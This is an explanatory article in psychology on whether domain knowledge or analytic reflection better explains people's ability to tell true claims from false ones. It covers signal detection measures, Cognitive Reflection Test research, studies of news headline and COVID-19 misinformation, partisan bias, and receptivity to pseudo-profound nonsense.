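# Domain Knowledge and Reasoning Ability as Sources of Truth Discernment

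## Two sources of accurate judgment and how they are measured

Truth discernment is a person's success in telling true claims from false ones. Psychologists measure it by showing people a mix of true and false claims and calculating how much more often they accept the true ones. People differ widely in truth discernment, and researchers have mostly studied two possible explanations, domain knowledge and analytic thinking. Domain knowledge is accurate stored information about the subject of a claim. Analytic thinking is the ability and disposition to question a first answer and reason the problem through. People who have more of one tend to have more of the other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The answer affects how well we should expect a thoughtful person to judge claims outside her own field.

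A metallurgist would immediately and correctly accept the claim that ordinary stainless steel rusts more easily after several hours at about 650 °C. At that temperature, carbon in the steel combines with chromium along the borders between the metal's crystals, leaving too little chromium beside them to form the thin oxide film that protects the rest of the steel. A lawyer who reads carefully and takes nothing on trust would find no contradiction in the claim, but nothing she knows is relevant enough to settle whether it is true. She might lean towards rejecting it because steel pans survive years on a stove, or towards accepting it because great heat alters most materials.

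Suppose, though, that the claim also says 30 of 40 welded joints in a trial rusted, a failure rate of 60 percent. The lawyer does the division, gets 75 percent and sees the error. The metallurgist, who already knows the general point, may not notice it. Anyone who knows school arithmetic and has the patience to check can find errors like this from the text alone, so the lawyer is at least as able as the expert to catch them.

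### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

A person can avoid believing any false claim by believing nothing, so researchers separate truth discernment from the acceptance threshold, which is how readily a person accepts any claim, true or false. Suppose Anna and Boris each judge 15 true and 15 false claims. Anna accepts 12 true claims and 6 false ones. Boris, who is harder to convince, accepts 9 true claims and 3 false ones.

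| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 9 of 15 (0.60) |
| False claims accepted | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 3 of 15 (0.20) |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correct judgments | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Boris would look twice as good as Anna in a study that used only false claims, and Anna would look better in one that used only true claims. When tested on both kinds, they discern equally well and differ only in their thresholds.

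The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, explain how to apply it to judgments of truth. The theory assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less true, and that she accepts whatever lies above some line. True claims strike her as truer on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two groups, and c marks where she draws the line. With H for the share of true claims accepted and FA for the share of false claims accepted,

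d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 0.84 and 0.4 becomes about −0.25. For Anna, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. A negative c means a low threshold, hence a readiness to accept, and a positive c means a high one.

The simple difference and d′ agree about Anna and Boris because their scores mirror each other, but the two measures can disagree. Someone who accepts 7 of 10 true claims and 3 of 10 false ones has a difference of 0.40 and a d′ of 1.05, while someone who accepts 5 true claims and 1 false one has the same difference but a d′ of 1.28. Researchers comparing groups with very different thresholds should therefore check both. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and they give an infinite d′ for perfect scores. A common correction replaces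 a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims of that kind. This would give a perfect judge of 15 true and 15 false claims a d′ of about 3.7.

Threshold and discernment can also be correlated. When Batailler and colleagues reanalysed earlier data on news headlines, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones and somewhat more inclined to call any headline fake.

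### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The usual measure of analytic thinking in this research is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. It consists of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the pair costs x + (x + 1.00), which equals 1.10 when x is 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents.

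Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the wrong answer comes to mind first, even in people who end up with the right one. On the answer sheets, he found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents" but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, as one would expect if only the second group had noticed that the obvious answer was wrong. People also did much better on a similar puzzle, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and one costs 13 cents more than the other, because no easy answer comes to mind and they have to calculate.

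Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. A third solved none of the puzzles and 17 percent solved all three. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scores correlated at 0.44 with the SAT, the American college entrance examination, and at 0.43 with a 12-minute test of general ability that employers use. They correlated at only 0.22 with need for cognition, a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, so people who enjoy thinking are only somewhat more likely to catch their own mistakes.

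Frederick acknowledged that reading comprehension and mathematical skill surely help on the CRT, and researchers have since argued about how much the test measures beyond these skills. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) separated the part of people's answers that reflected numeric ability from the part that reflected checking intuitions. In their two studies, numeric ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and checking intuitions did not add to this predictive power.

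*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the CRT measures more than mathematical ability. It was a joint project of researchers who had disagreed in print, two of whom had earlier argued that the CRT was just a mathematics test. They gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight mathematics questions of similar difficulty without tempting wrong answers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75, which is very high for tests that supposedly measure different things. Still, the CRT better predicted beliefs about matters such as evolution and the paranormal, choices about money and risk, and above all performance on trick questions with little or no mathematics in them. The mathematics questions were better only at predicting plain numeracy. On this evidence, the CRT measures a habit of checking one's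 answers, along with a large amount of mathematical ability.

Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, point out that the puzzles in the original test have appeared in so many studies and popular books that many participants may already know them. For a participant who remembers the answer "5 cents", that puzzle measures memory.

### Knowledge quizzes, and why the two measures overlap

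Knowledge quizzes are simpler in design. The researcher writes questions with settled answers in one field, usually true-or-false or with a few options each, and counts the correct answers. Some of these will be lucky guesses. On a 20-item true-or-false quiz, a person who knows nothing will get about 10 right. Researchers can correct for guessing by subtracting W/(k − 1) from the score, where W is the number of wrong answers and k is the number of options per question. They can also offer a "don't know" option, but then the score depends partly on how willing people are to guess. A quiz also covers only a small part of a field. From a dozen general science questions, a researcher can infer something about a person's schooling but very little about whether she knows how stainless steel rusts. A quiz therefore measures the relevant domain knowledge better when its questions are closer to the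 claims that people go on to judge.

In a typical study, each participant takes both kinds of test and then judges a set of claims. It is hard to tell which score predicts discernment better because the scores overlap, for two reasons.

People who are good at thinking and willing to do it learn more. Frederick, summarising earlier work on need for cognition, notes that people high in it do better on trivia and arithmetic tests, know more in general and remember more of what they come across. This habit of thinking builds up their knowledge over years, and a quiz given today measures that accumulated knowledge.

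Tests of reasoning also reward things a person has learned. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has emphasized this point most. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009), he borrows the word "mindware" from David Perkins of Harvard to describe the rules, data, procedures and strategies that people must retrieve from memory in order to think rationally. His example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses a case but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy people. How likely is it that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease? The most common answer is 95 percent. The correct answer is about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people about 51 will test positive and only one of them is ill. People who know about base rates see at once that the rarity of the disease matters. Others may think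 for a long time without considering it, although a patient person could also reach the answer by counting imaginary patients.

Another of his puzzles requires no special knowledge. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne's marital status is not given. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. More than 80 percent of people say that they cannot tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases when told to, but few do so unprompted.

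Few puzzles separate reasoning from knowledge as cleanly as the one about Anne. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2016), Stanovich said that almost all the tasks psychologists use to study biased reasoning draw on both processing and knowledge, in different proportions. He was slower to accept this about the CRT. In 2011 he, Toplak and West wrote that the test clearly did not assess gaps in knowledge. By 2016, according to *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017), they accepted that even the bat-and-ball puzzle is easier for people who calculate automatically.

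Estimates of the correlation between mindware and general ability have also risen. Stanovich put it at 0.25 to 0.35 in 2009. In a later interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he gave 0.45 to 0.55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, based on tests he and his colleagues had built in the meantime. Both ranges are low enough that some clever people may never have learned the relevant rule. But if the higher range is right, a study that measures only ability also indirectly measures a fair amount of knowledge.

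Overlap of this kind makes statistical comparisons sensitive to measurement error. When two correlated scores are used together to predict an outcome, the one measured more precisely tends to be credited with the predictive power they share. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the raw CRT score had a weight of 0.29 in predicting beliefs and the raw mathematics score 0.17. Correcting for measurement error in the mathematics score alone changed the weights to 0.24 and 0.21, while correcting the CRT alone changed them to 0.42 and 0.04. The same caution applies to any study that compares a CRT with a short, rough knowledge quiz and concludes that thinking matters more than knowledge. Experiments that vary either thinking or knowledge while holding the other fixed are much more informative.

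### Why reflection needs material

There is good reason to expect that extra thought will sometimes make no difference. Stanovich told Visser that in a mindware gap, a person who deliberates has no access to the stored knowledge needed to replace an intuitive answer with a correct one.

The CRT itself provides some evidence. Late in their study, Meyer and colleagues showed participants which of their answers were wrong and let them try again, so participants no longer had to catch their own mistakes. If people had failed only because they did not stop to check, scores should have risen sharply. The average rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people corrected fewer than one in four of their errors. Some may not have bothered to try again, so this is only a rough guide to how many lacked the mathematics. Still, haste is unlikely to explain all the remaining errors.

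Stupple and colleagues used response times to test whether wrong answers on the CRT come from laziness. If they do, people who take longer should do clearly better. Among 391 undergraduates, the link between time and accuracy was weak, and on two of the three puzzles, those who gave the tempting wrong answer were no quicker than those who gave the right one. The researchers suggest that some people put effort into unproductive thinking, and call them "cognitive wastrels" as opposed to cognitive misers. They also describe experiments by Thompson and colleagues in which hard-to-read print slowed people down without generally improving their answers. In two of those experiments, only people with higher SAT scores improved, although other researchers interpret that result more cautiously.

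These studies concern puzzles that state every fact a person needs to solve them, apart from some arithmetic. A claim about stainless steel contains far less of the information a reader needs to judge it.

### An illustrative model

A small formula helps to keep the pieces apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and its purpose is to show how knowledge and reflection could depend on each other:

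accuracy = d·r + (1 − d·r)·g

Here d is the share of claims that a person could settle by thinking, either because she knows facts that decide them or because they contain a defect she can see in the text. The probability that she settles such a claim is r. She guesses on the rest, and g is the accuracy of her guesses. If half the claims are true, guesses unrelated to the truth are right half the time, so g = 0.5.

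Suppose she judges 100 claims and could settle 60 of them, so d = 0.6. If she follows through on half of those (r = 0.5), she settles 30, guesses on the other 70 and gets 35 of those right by luck, for an accuracy of 0.65. If training or a well-timed reminder raises r to 0.9, she settles 54, guesses on 46 and reaches 0.77. If she has no relevant knowledge and the claims have no visible defects, d = 0, and she guesses on all 100 and gets 50 right whether she thinks hard or not.

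| Share she could settle (d) | Accuracy at r = 0.5 | Accuracy at r = 0.9 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gain from more reflection is d × (1 − g) × the rise in r, so it shrinks in proportion as d shrinks. Likewise, the gain from more knowledge shrinks in proportion as r shrinks. A person with d = 0.9 who hardly ever consults what she knows (r = 0.1) has an accuracy of 0.545, the same as someone who usually consults what she knows (r = 0.9) but could settle only one claim in ten (d = 0.1).

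For a person who either settles a claim or guesses blindly, truth discernment in the simple sense, the difference between the acceptance rates for true and false claims, equals d·r. Anna and Boris both have d·r = 0.4. Their acceptance rates differ only because Anna accepts two-thirds of the claims she cannot settle and Boris accepts one-third. We cannot tell from their scores whether either of them knows a lot and thinks little or the reverse. To find out, a researcher has to measure d and r separately or change one of them by experiment.

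The formula assumes that anyone who reflects on a claim they could settle gets it right, but Stupple and colleagues point out that people also spend time justifying a wrong first answer. The formula also has no term for false beliefs. Stanovich calls these "contaminated mindware", and 4 of the 20 parts of his test of rational thinking measure them, including superstitions and conspiracy beliefs. Someone who has learned something false about steel may think carefully, rely on it, and do worse than someone who guesses.

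r is also not the same as slow thought. The metallurgist settled the claim about stainless steel in a second. Stanovich says in the Beautiful Minds interview that people can practise a sound rule until it comes to mind by itself, so a right answer may also be fast. In the model, such a person has an r close to 1 on claims in her field.

Treating d and r as independent may be an oversimplification. Stanovich (2018) proposed a scale of mindware, which Burič (2023) reproduces and tests in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*. At the bottom, a person lacks the relevant rule, so nothing conflicts with her first impression and she has no cue to stop. Further up, she knows the rule, and the better she knows it, the more likely she is to notice the conflict. At the top, the rule supplies the right answer as her first impression. If this is correct, knowledge raises r as well as d, and the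 lawyer would be least likely to use her careful habits where she knows least, because nothing would strike her as odd.

Burič's own data support this only weakly. He had 196 adults solve simple versions of reasoning problems under time pressure while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and took success as a sign that a rule had become automatic. People who did well also did somewhat better on the trick versions, but this advantage vanished once he took other measures into account. Success on the simple versions was also almost unrelated to signs that a person had noticed a clash, such as lower confidence. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to keep d and r separate for clarity, while remembering that they may rise together.

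The value of g is the most open to doubt. Blind guessing gives one half on a balanced set, but few people guess blindly. They go by who made the claim, how confidently the person put it and whether it resembles things they already believe. When these cues are reliable, they can raise g well above one half. Stanovich distinguishes benign environments, in which the cues are useful and nobody exploits the people who rely on them, from hostile ones, in which the cues mislead or other people arrange them to their own advantage. In a hostile environment g can fall below one half, so a persuader who chooses what the lawyer reads about stainless steel could make her less accurate than a coin toss.

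## News headlines: reflection and science knowledge measured in the same people

A common test of truth discernment asks participants to judge the accuracy of news headlines, usually laid out like Facebook posts. Some are true headlines from established outlets, and others are false ones that fact-checkers have debunked. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) gave this task and the CRT to 3,446 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. They concluded that people who believe false headlines mostly fail to think about them, and that few reason their way to what their party would like.

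Reflective people also tend to know more, so this result alone cannot show why high scorers do better. Researchers would also have to measure knowledge to find out.

### The COVID-19 study

Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, measured reflection and science knowledge in the same people. On 12 March 2020 they surveyed 853 American adults, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each participant saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to say whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would share it online.

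All participants also took a six-item CRT and a 17-item science quiz. Three of the CRT puzzles involved no arithmetic. In one of these, a runner passes the person in second place, and the test-taker has to say what place the runner is now in. The answer is second, though many people say first. The quiz covered basic facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria and whether lasers work by focusing sound waves.

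The table gives the change in answers, in standard deviations, for a person who scores one standard deviation higher on either test. Each gap is one coefficient minus the other.

| | CRT | Science quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | −0.148 | −0.080 |
| Belief in true headlines | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| Gap (effect on discernment) | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Gap after demographic controls | 0.133 | 0.147 |
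| Willingness to share false headlines | −0.177 | −0.082 |
| Willingness to share true headlines | −0.134 | −0.011 |
| Gap for sharing | 0.043 | 0.071 |

These effects are modest. A yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so −0.148 means the higher scorer was at most about 7 percentage points less likely to believe a given false headline.

The two tests predicted discernment about equally well. People with higher CRT scores believed fewer false headlines but did no better on true ones, so higher scores were associated with a higher acceptance threshold as well as better discernment. People who knew more science believed somewhat fewer false headlines and somewhat more true ones. These differences cancelled out, so science knowledge was associated with better discernment but no shift in threshold.

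A plausible explanation for the difference is that a careful reader can often find something wrong with a false headline, but finding nothing wrong with a true one gives her little reason to believe it. Knowledge can supply that reason. For example, someone who knows that soap breaks up the fatty envelope around a coronavirus has grounds to accept a headline that recommends washing hands with soap. The study did not test this explanation.

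The quiz probably understates what knowledge of the subject would contribute, since few questions on general science have any bearing on viruses.

### Would one predictor survive the other?

Scores on the reflection and science knowledge tests correlated at 0.40, so they probably overlapped in what they predicted. In their main analysis of discernment, Pennycook and colleagues entered the predictors one at a time, controlling for age, gender, education and ethnicity. That analysis shows that both predict discernment, but not how much each would add to the other's prediction.

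The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two effects in a joint model. If two standardised predictors have separate effects of b₁ and b₂ and correlate at r, the first has an effect of (b₁ − r·b₂) / (1 − r²) when both are in the model. This is (0.156 − 0.40 × 0.159) / 0.84 = 0.110 for the CRT and 0.115 for the science quiz. Each effect would shrink by a little under a third, and the two would remain about equal.

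Correcting for measurement error would reverse the order of the two effects, giving about 0.13 for the CRT and about 0.11 for the quiz. The six CRT puzzles had a reliability of 0.69 and the quiz 0.77, where 1 means no random error. The corrected effects are rough estimates that ignore how answers cluster by person and by headline, and neither they nor the uncorrected effects justify calling only one of the predictors real.

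The researchers did put all their measures into one model for two other outcomes, how worried participants were about COVID-19 and how often they checked the news about it. Science knowledge alone was uncorrelated with worry (−0.001). With the other measures included, people who knew more science were somewhat more worried (0.10), while people with higher CRT scores were less worried (−0.17). The overlap between the two tests had hidden the link between knowledge and worry. This is the only joint comparison of the two abilities in the article's main text.

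Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres later studied people's beliefs about contested scientific issues rather than headlines. They found that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of those beliefs across issues. Reasoning ability was also generally associated with pro-science beliefs.

### Pooling the headline experiments

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on headlines. It pools raw data from 31 American experiments, covering 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people, in a single signal detection model. Participants were right about 68 percent of the time on both true and false headlines. People with higher CRT scores discerned better (coefficient 0.66, 95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.81). They were also more inclined to call any headline false (−0.19), so most of their advantage was in spotting false headlines,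 as in the COVID-19 study.

Formal education had almost no effect on discernment (0.07, with an interval starting at zero). More educated people were slightly more likely to believe headlines in general, which made them more accurate on true headlines and less accurate on false ones. Years of schooling are a poor measure of domain knowledge, so this result does not show that knowledge doesn't help. Someone with an accounting degree may not know how vaccines work or what a particular senator has said. The model also included CRT scores, so the education estimate leaves out any benefit that came through better reasoning.

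None of the eight factors in the analysis was a test of knowledge, but the age difference might reflect it indirectly. Older people discerned better than younger ones (0.38), even though they share more false news online and have weaker digital skills. They may have followed politics for longer and so know more about what makes a political headline plausible, but they could also differ in other ways, such as how seriously they take an online survey.

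High CRT scorers do not seem to do better only because they notice which outlet published a story and distrust obscure ones. Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Who falls for fake news?*, using three online surveys with 1,606 participants. The link between analytic thinking and disbelief in false headlines was the same whether or not the source was shown, and showing the source did not change how accurate people thought the headlines were. The pooled data are less clear on the second point, since Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that displayed sources.

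In the same surveys, people who overclaimed, or said they knew more than they did, rated false headlines as more accurate. Self-reported knowledge may therefore be misleading, and a quiz with settled answers is a better measure.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, replicated the link between the CRT and discernment on two topics. In the first study, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines, and in the second, 222 people in Britain and the United States judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. CRT scores correlated with d′ at 0.30 for politics and 0.32 for vaccines, accounting for about a tenth of the differences between people in discernment. The scores were unrelated to the acceptance threshold in both studies (0.02 and −0.01), contrary to the pooled finding that reflective people are more sceptical. Whether reflection raises the threshold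 may depend on the sample or the materials, but its link with better discernment has been more consistent.

People's threshold for accepting claims mattered a good deal for who accepted false ones, as did partisan bias, but none of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured reliably predicted either across both topics. Teaching people to reflect might do little for those who believe false claims because they tend to believe most claims.

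### Giving people more or less time

The findings so far are all correlations between traits. To test whether thinking itself affects discernment, researchers have varied how much thought people give the same headline. This holds knowledge fixed, because people don't learn about a headline's subject by looking at it longer.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) first had people judge headlines within 7 seconds while doing a task that occupied their memory. People could then reconsider with no time limit or memory task. Their second answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. Belief in true ones hardly rose. Another group answered without constraints from the start, and its answers were also more accurate than the first group's hurried ones. Accuracy improved whether or not the headlines suited people's politics. The pattern resembles the CRT results in the COVID-19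 study, where reflection reduced belief in false headlines but did not affect belief in true ones.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, imposed a deadline without the memory task. They analysed the answers of 760 Americans who each judged 32 headlines, about half of them with 6 seconds per headline and the rest with no time limit. Accuracy was 69.6 percent with the deadline and 72.7 percent without it, a difference of about one headline per person. Here, though, the deadline reduced accuracy on true and false headlines equally. The two experiments differed in the memory task, the deadline and the headlines, so it is hard to say why their results disagree.

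The 6-second deadline did not noticeably reduce the advantage of people with high CRT scores, either, as it should have if they did better by taking longer over each headline. The estimated change was close to zero (−0.04), although the interval from −0.19 to 0.11 leaves room for a moderate drop. Much of the advantage may come from facts that reflective people have already learned and checks that have become automatic. Or 6 seconds may be enough time to reflect, since the median answer in a pilot with no limit took only 6.9 seconds.

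A gentler intervention changes what people attend to without changing how much time they have. In a second study in March 2020, with 856 participants, Pennycook and colleagues asked half the sample to rate the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19 before saying which COVID-19 headlines they would share. This reminder made sharing discernment 2.8 times as high, although discernment was close to zero without it. The effect did not differ detectably by CRT score or science knowledge.

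The reminder worked by bringing out opinions that people already had. It raised sharing most for the headlines that participants in the first study had thought accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 between perceived accuracy and the reminder's effect across the 30 headlines. Since the reminder supplied no information, it could help only where people's own judgment was right. It would presumably also have increased sharing of a false headline that most people believed. Later experiments on guided reflection, which prompt people to examine a headline more thoroughly, also raise the question of what knowledge people already have to draw on.

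### Reflection in the service of a party

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School has argued that reflection can make political judgments worse. In his account, people use their reasoning ability to defend beliefs that mark them as loyal members of their group, and better reasoners do this more effectively. He and his colleagues had found that political divisions over gun control and the risks of climate change were wider among people with stronger analytic skills. His theory predicts that partisans with high CRT scores will be especially likely to believe false headlines that flatter their own side.

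Pennycook and Rand tested this prediction in 2019 and found the opposite. High scorers were better at rejecting false headlines even when the headlines were congenial, and people in general discerned better among congenial headlines than uncongenial ones. But this result does not rule out every form of Kahan's idea, because reflection could improve discernment and increase partisan bias in the same person. Signal detection theory treats partisan bias as a difference in thresholds, meaning that a person needs less evidence to accept a headline when it suits her side.

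In a hypothetical example, a less reflective partisan has a d′ of 1.0 and thresholds (c) of −0.1 for congenial headlines and 0.1 for uncongenial ones. A more reflective partisan has a d′ of 1.6 and thresholds of −0.3 and 0.3.

| Share of headlines accepted | Less reflective | More reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 73% | 86% |
| Uncongenial, true | 66% | 69% |
| Congenial, false | 34% | 31% |
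| Uncongenial, false | 27% | 14% |

The reflective partisan is more accurate than the other partisan in every row. She also treats the two sides more unequally, with a gap of 17 percentage points between congenial and uncongenial false headlines, compared with 7 for the other partisan. Her results would count as evidence that reflection helps if a study measured only discernment, but as evidence for Kahan if it measured polarisation.

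Several teams have measured both effects, including Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), who fixed their analysis before collecting the data for *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*. They had 1,353 Argentines judge 30 statements by Argentine politicians that an independent organisation had already fact-checked. The table compares their results with those of the studies described above and the reanalysis by Batailler and colleagues.

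| Study | Better discernment with higher CRT | Higher acceptance threshold | Stronger partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batailler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sultan and colleagues, 2022 experiment | Yes | No | Yes, when untimed |
| Perez Santangelo and Solovey | Not reliably | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sultan and colleagues, 2024 pooled data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hubeny and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

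The results in the last column are mixed, and the effects that do appear are small. In the 2022 experiment, the interval for the extra partisan bias of reflective people ran from 0.01 to 0.22. Under time pressure, this extra bias was no longer distinguishable from zero, as one might expect if rationalising takes time, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups was uncertain. Ordinary partisan bias is much larger and appears in all these studies. Among the Argentine participants, agreement between a statement and a person's politics shifted belief by 0.663, while CRT scores changed the size of that shift by only 0.016.

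The kind of news may explain some of the disagreement. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* separates hard news, which concerns policy, from soft news, which covers sensational and human-interest stories. The researchers combined data from existing studies, added independent ratings of how hard or soft each item was, and ran new experiments in the United States and Greece. People with higher reflection scores showed more political bias, but only with hard news. In the combined data, higher reflection scores were associated with better discernment for both kinds of news, although the two experiments did not consistently find this. Earlier headline research had mostly used soft news, while Kahan's side of the debate had studied policy arguments, so each side may have been right about the material it used.

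Reflection may also help people on one side of politics more than those on the other. PsyPost's *Psychologists uncover frightening results after examining susceptibility to fake news in Hungary* (2023) describes a Hungarian replication of the 2019 study by Faragó and colleagues. Opponents of the conservative government made more use of their analytic ability to question false news, while government supporters struggled to tell real news from false.

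Partisan bias can arise without a wish to protect one's group. Perez Santangelo and Solovey point out that people who read outlets on their own side acquire beliefs that affect how they judge new claims, even if they reason about those claims quite fairly. If so, some of what looks like motivated reflection is ordinary reflection on one-sided knowledge. This would matter most for policy news, because a committed partisan knows many facts and arguments about taxes or immigration, nearly all from one side, and a reflective partisan is more likely to draw on them. Experiments that only compare CRT scores with judgments cannot distinguish this explanation from Kahan's.

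### Harder subjects, and the headlines that researchers choose

If knowledge matters, people should find headlines harder to judge when the subject is more technical. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, with a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. They randomly assigned each person to judge six headlines on one of three topics. Participants correctly classified 73 percent of headlines about the war in Ukraine, 70 percent about climate change and 67 percent about vaccination. People with a higher need for cognition did slightly better, by about the same amount on each topic, while education had no significant effect.

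The researchers had expected the two scientific topics to be harder because fewer people have the relevant education. The result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. The largest difference is about a third of a headline per person, and the survey did not test what participants knew. The survey also took place in the summer of 2024, when the war was constantly in the news. People also seem to have been more willing to accept scientific headlines than political ones, whether the headlines were true or false.

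The order of topics by difficulty also varies between studies. Hubeny and colleagues' participants were far better at telling true from false on vaccine statements (average d′ of 1.21) than on political headlines (0.52). The two results came from different samples, and researchers had written or selected different items for each topic. How hard a topic looks depends heavily on which items researchers choose.

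That choice probably makes knowledge look less important than it is. Many false headlines contradict things that almost every adult knows. In one experiment that Pennycook and Rand describe, a false headline said that Trump, as president, would ban every television show that promoted gay activity, and only 5 percent of participants thought it accurate when they first saw it. Rejecting it takes only a rough idea of what American presidents can do and how television works. Participants differ little in whether they have that knowledge and more in whether they stop to use it, so differences in knowledge cannot explain much about who believes such a headline.

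In the previous section's model, discernment equals d·r, the share of claims a person could settle multiplied by the chance that she follows through. The 68 percent accuracy in the pooled data corresponds to a d·r of 0.36. Suppose d is about 0.8 for nearly everyone on ordinary headlines, and r averages 0.45. If d varies only between 0.75 and 0.85, discernment varies between 0.34 and 0.38. If r varies between 0.3 and 0.6, discernment varies between 0.24 and 0.48. In a study of these people, reflection would explain much of the variation in discernment and knowledge very little, though nobody could have settled anything without the shared knowledge. The reverse would be true for the claim about stainless steel, where d is close to 0 for the lawyer and close to 1 for the metallurgist. Other combinations of d and r would fit the average equally well, so the case for a high d rests on the content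 of the headlines.

The Argentine study offers a partial check, because its statements came from politicians and named no outlet that could hint at whether they were true. A reader cannot dismiss a politician's claim about the country's economy as bizarre, and will usually need to know the figures to judge it. Reflection had no reliable link with discernment in this study (0.016, interval −0.015 to 0.046). Reflective people may have lacked the facts, which would explain this result, but the study also used only three CRT puzzles and controlled for numeracy, and either choice could have hidden a real effect.

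Researchers also screen their materials before a study begins. For the 2022 experiment, Sultan and colleagues dropped headlines that almost everyone in an earlier sample had judged correctly or almost everyone had judged wrongly, and then those that more than 40 percent of a test sample recognised. Bertolotti and colleagues kept headlines that between 50 and 75 percent of volunteers had classified correctly and rewrote the others. This screening has a good statistical reason, because an item that everyone gets right or wrong cannot show differences between ordinary participants. But it also removes false claims that fool nearly every layperson and no specialist, which are the claims on which expertise matters most.

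## Impressive nonsense: when pausing to think helps and when training does

Sentences that sound impressive but mean nothing let psychologists separate reflection from knowledge more cleanly than headlines do, because the researcher who writes such a sentence knows exactly what is wrong with it. She can choose whether finding the fault takes only ordinary English or some science. Then she can either make people think harder about the sentence or compare people who have studied the subject with people who haven't.

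In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and asked people to judge them. They called the results "pseudo-profound bullshit", a label other researchers have kept for empty assertions presented as true and meaningful. People who reflected less and had weaker verbal and numerical skills were more easily impressed. As with headlines, this correlation cannot show how much reflection contributes by itself.

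### Asking people to explain their judgment

Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, describes three studies by the psychologists Littrell, Meyers and Fugelsang. They tested explanatory reflection, an exercise in which people think critically about their reasons for a belief and try to put those reasons in a form they could explain to others. The exercise made people less receptive to pseudo-profound sentences but had no effect on their receptivity to scientific-sounding nonsense or fake news.

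Explaining lowered ratings for the vague sentences but not for all three kinds of material. If it had only raised people's threshold for acceptance, ratings should have fallen for all three, so the vague sentences probably had some feature that made the exercise useful.

Every word in "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is familiar, so a reader who has to explain the sentence can ask how wholeness could quiet something, and she will probably find no answer. The sentence "The viscosity of a closed orbit rises with the entropy of its boundary charge" is invented scientific nonsense. A physicist knows that viscosity is a property of materials such as fluids and that an orbit is a path, so it cannot have any, but someone who never studied physics cannot tell whether physicists talk like this. In the illustrative model, d would be fairly high for the first sentence and close to zero for the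 second.

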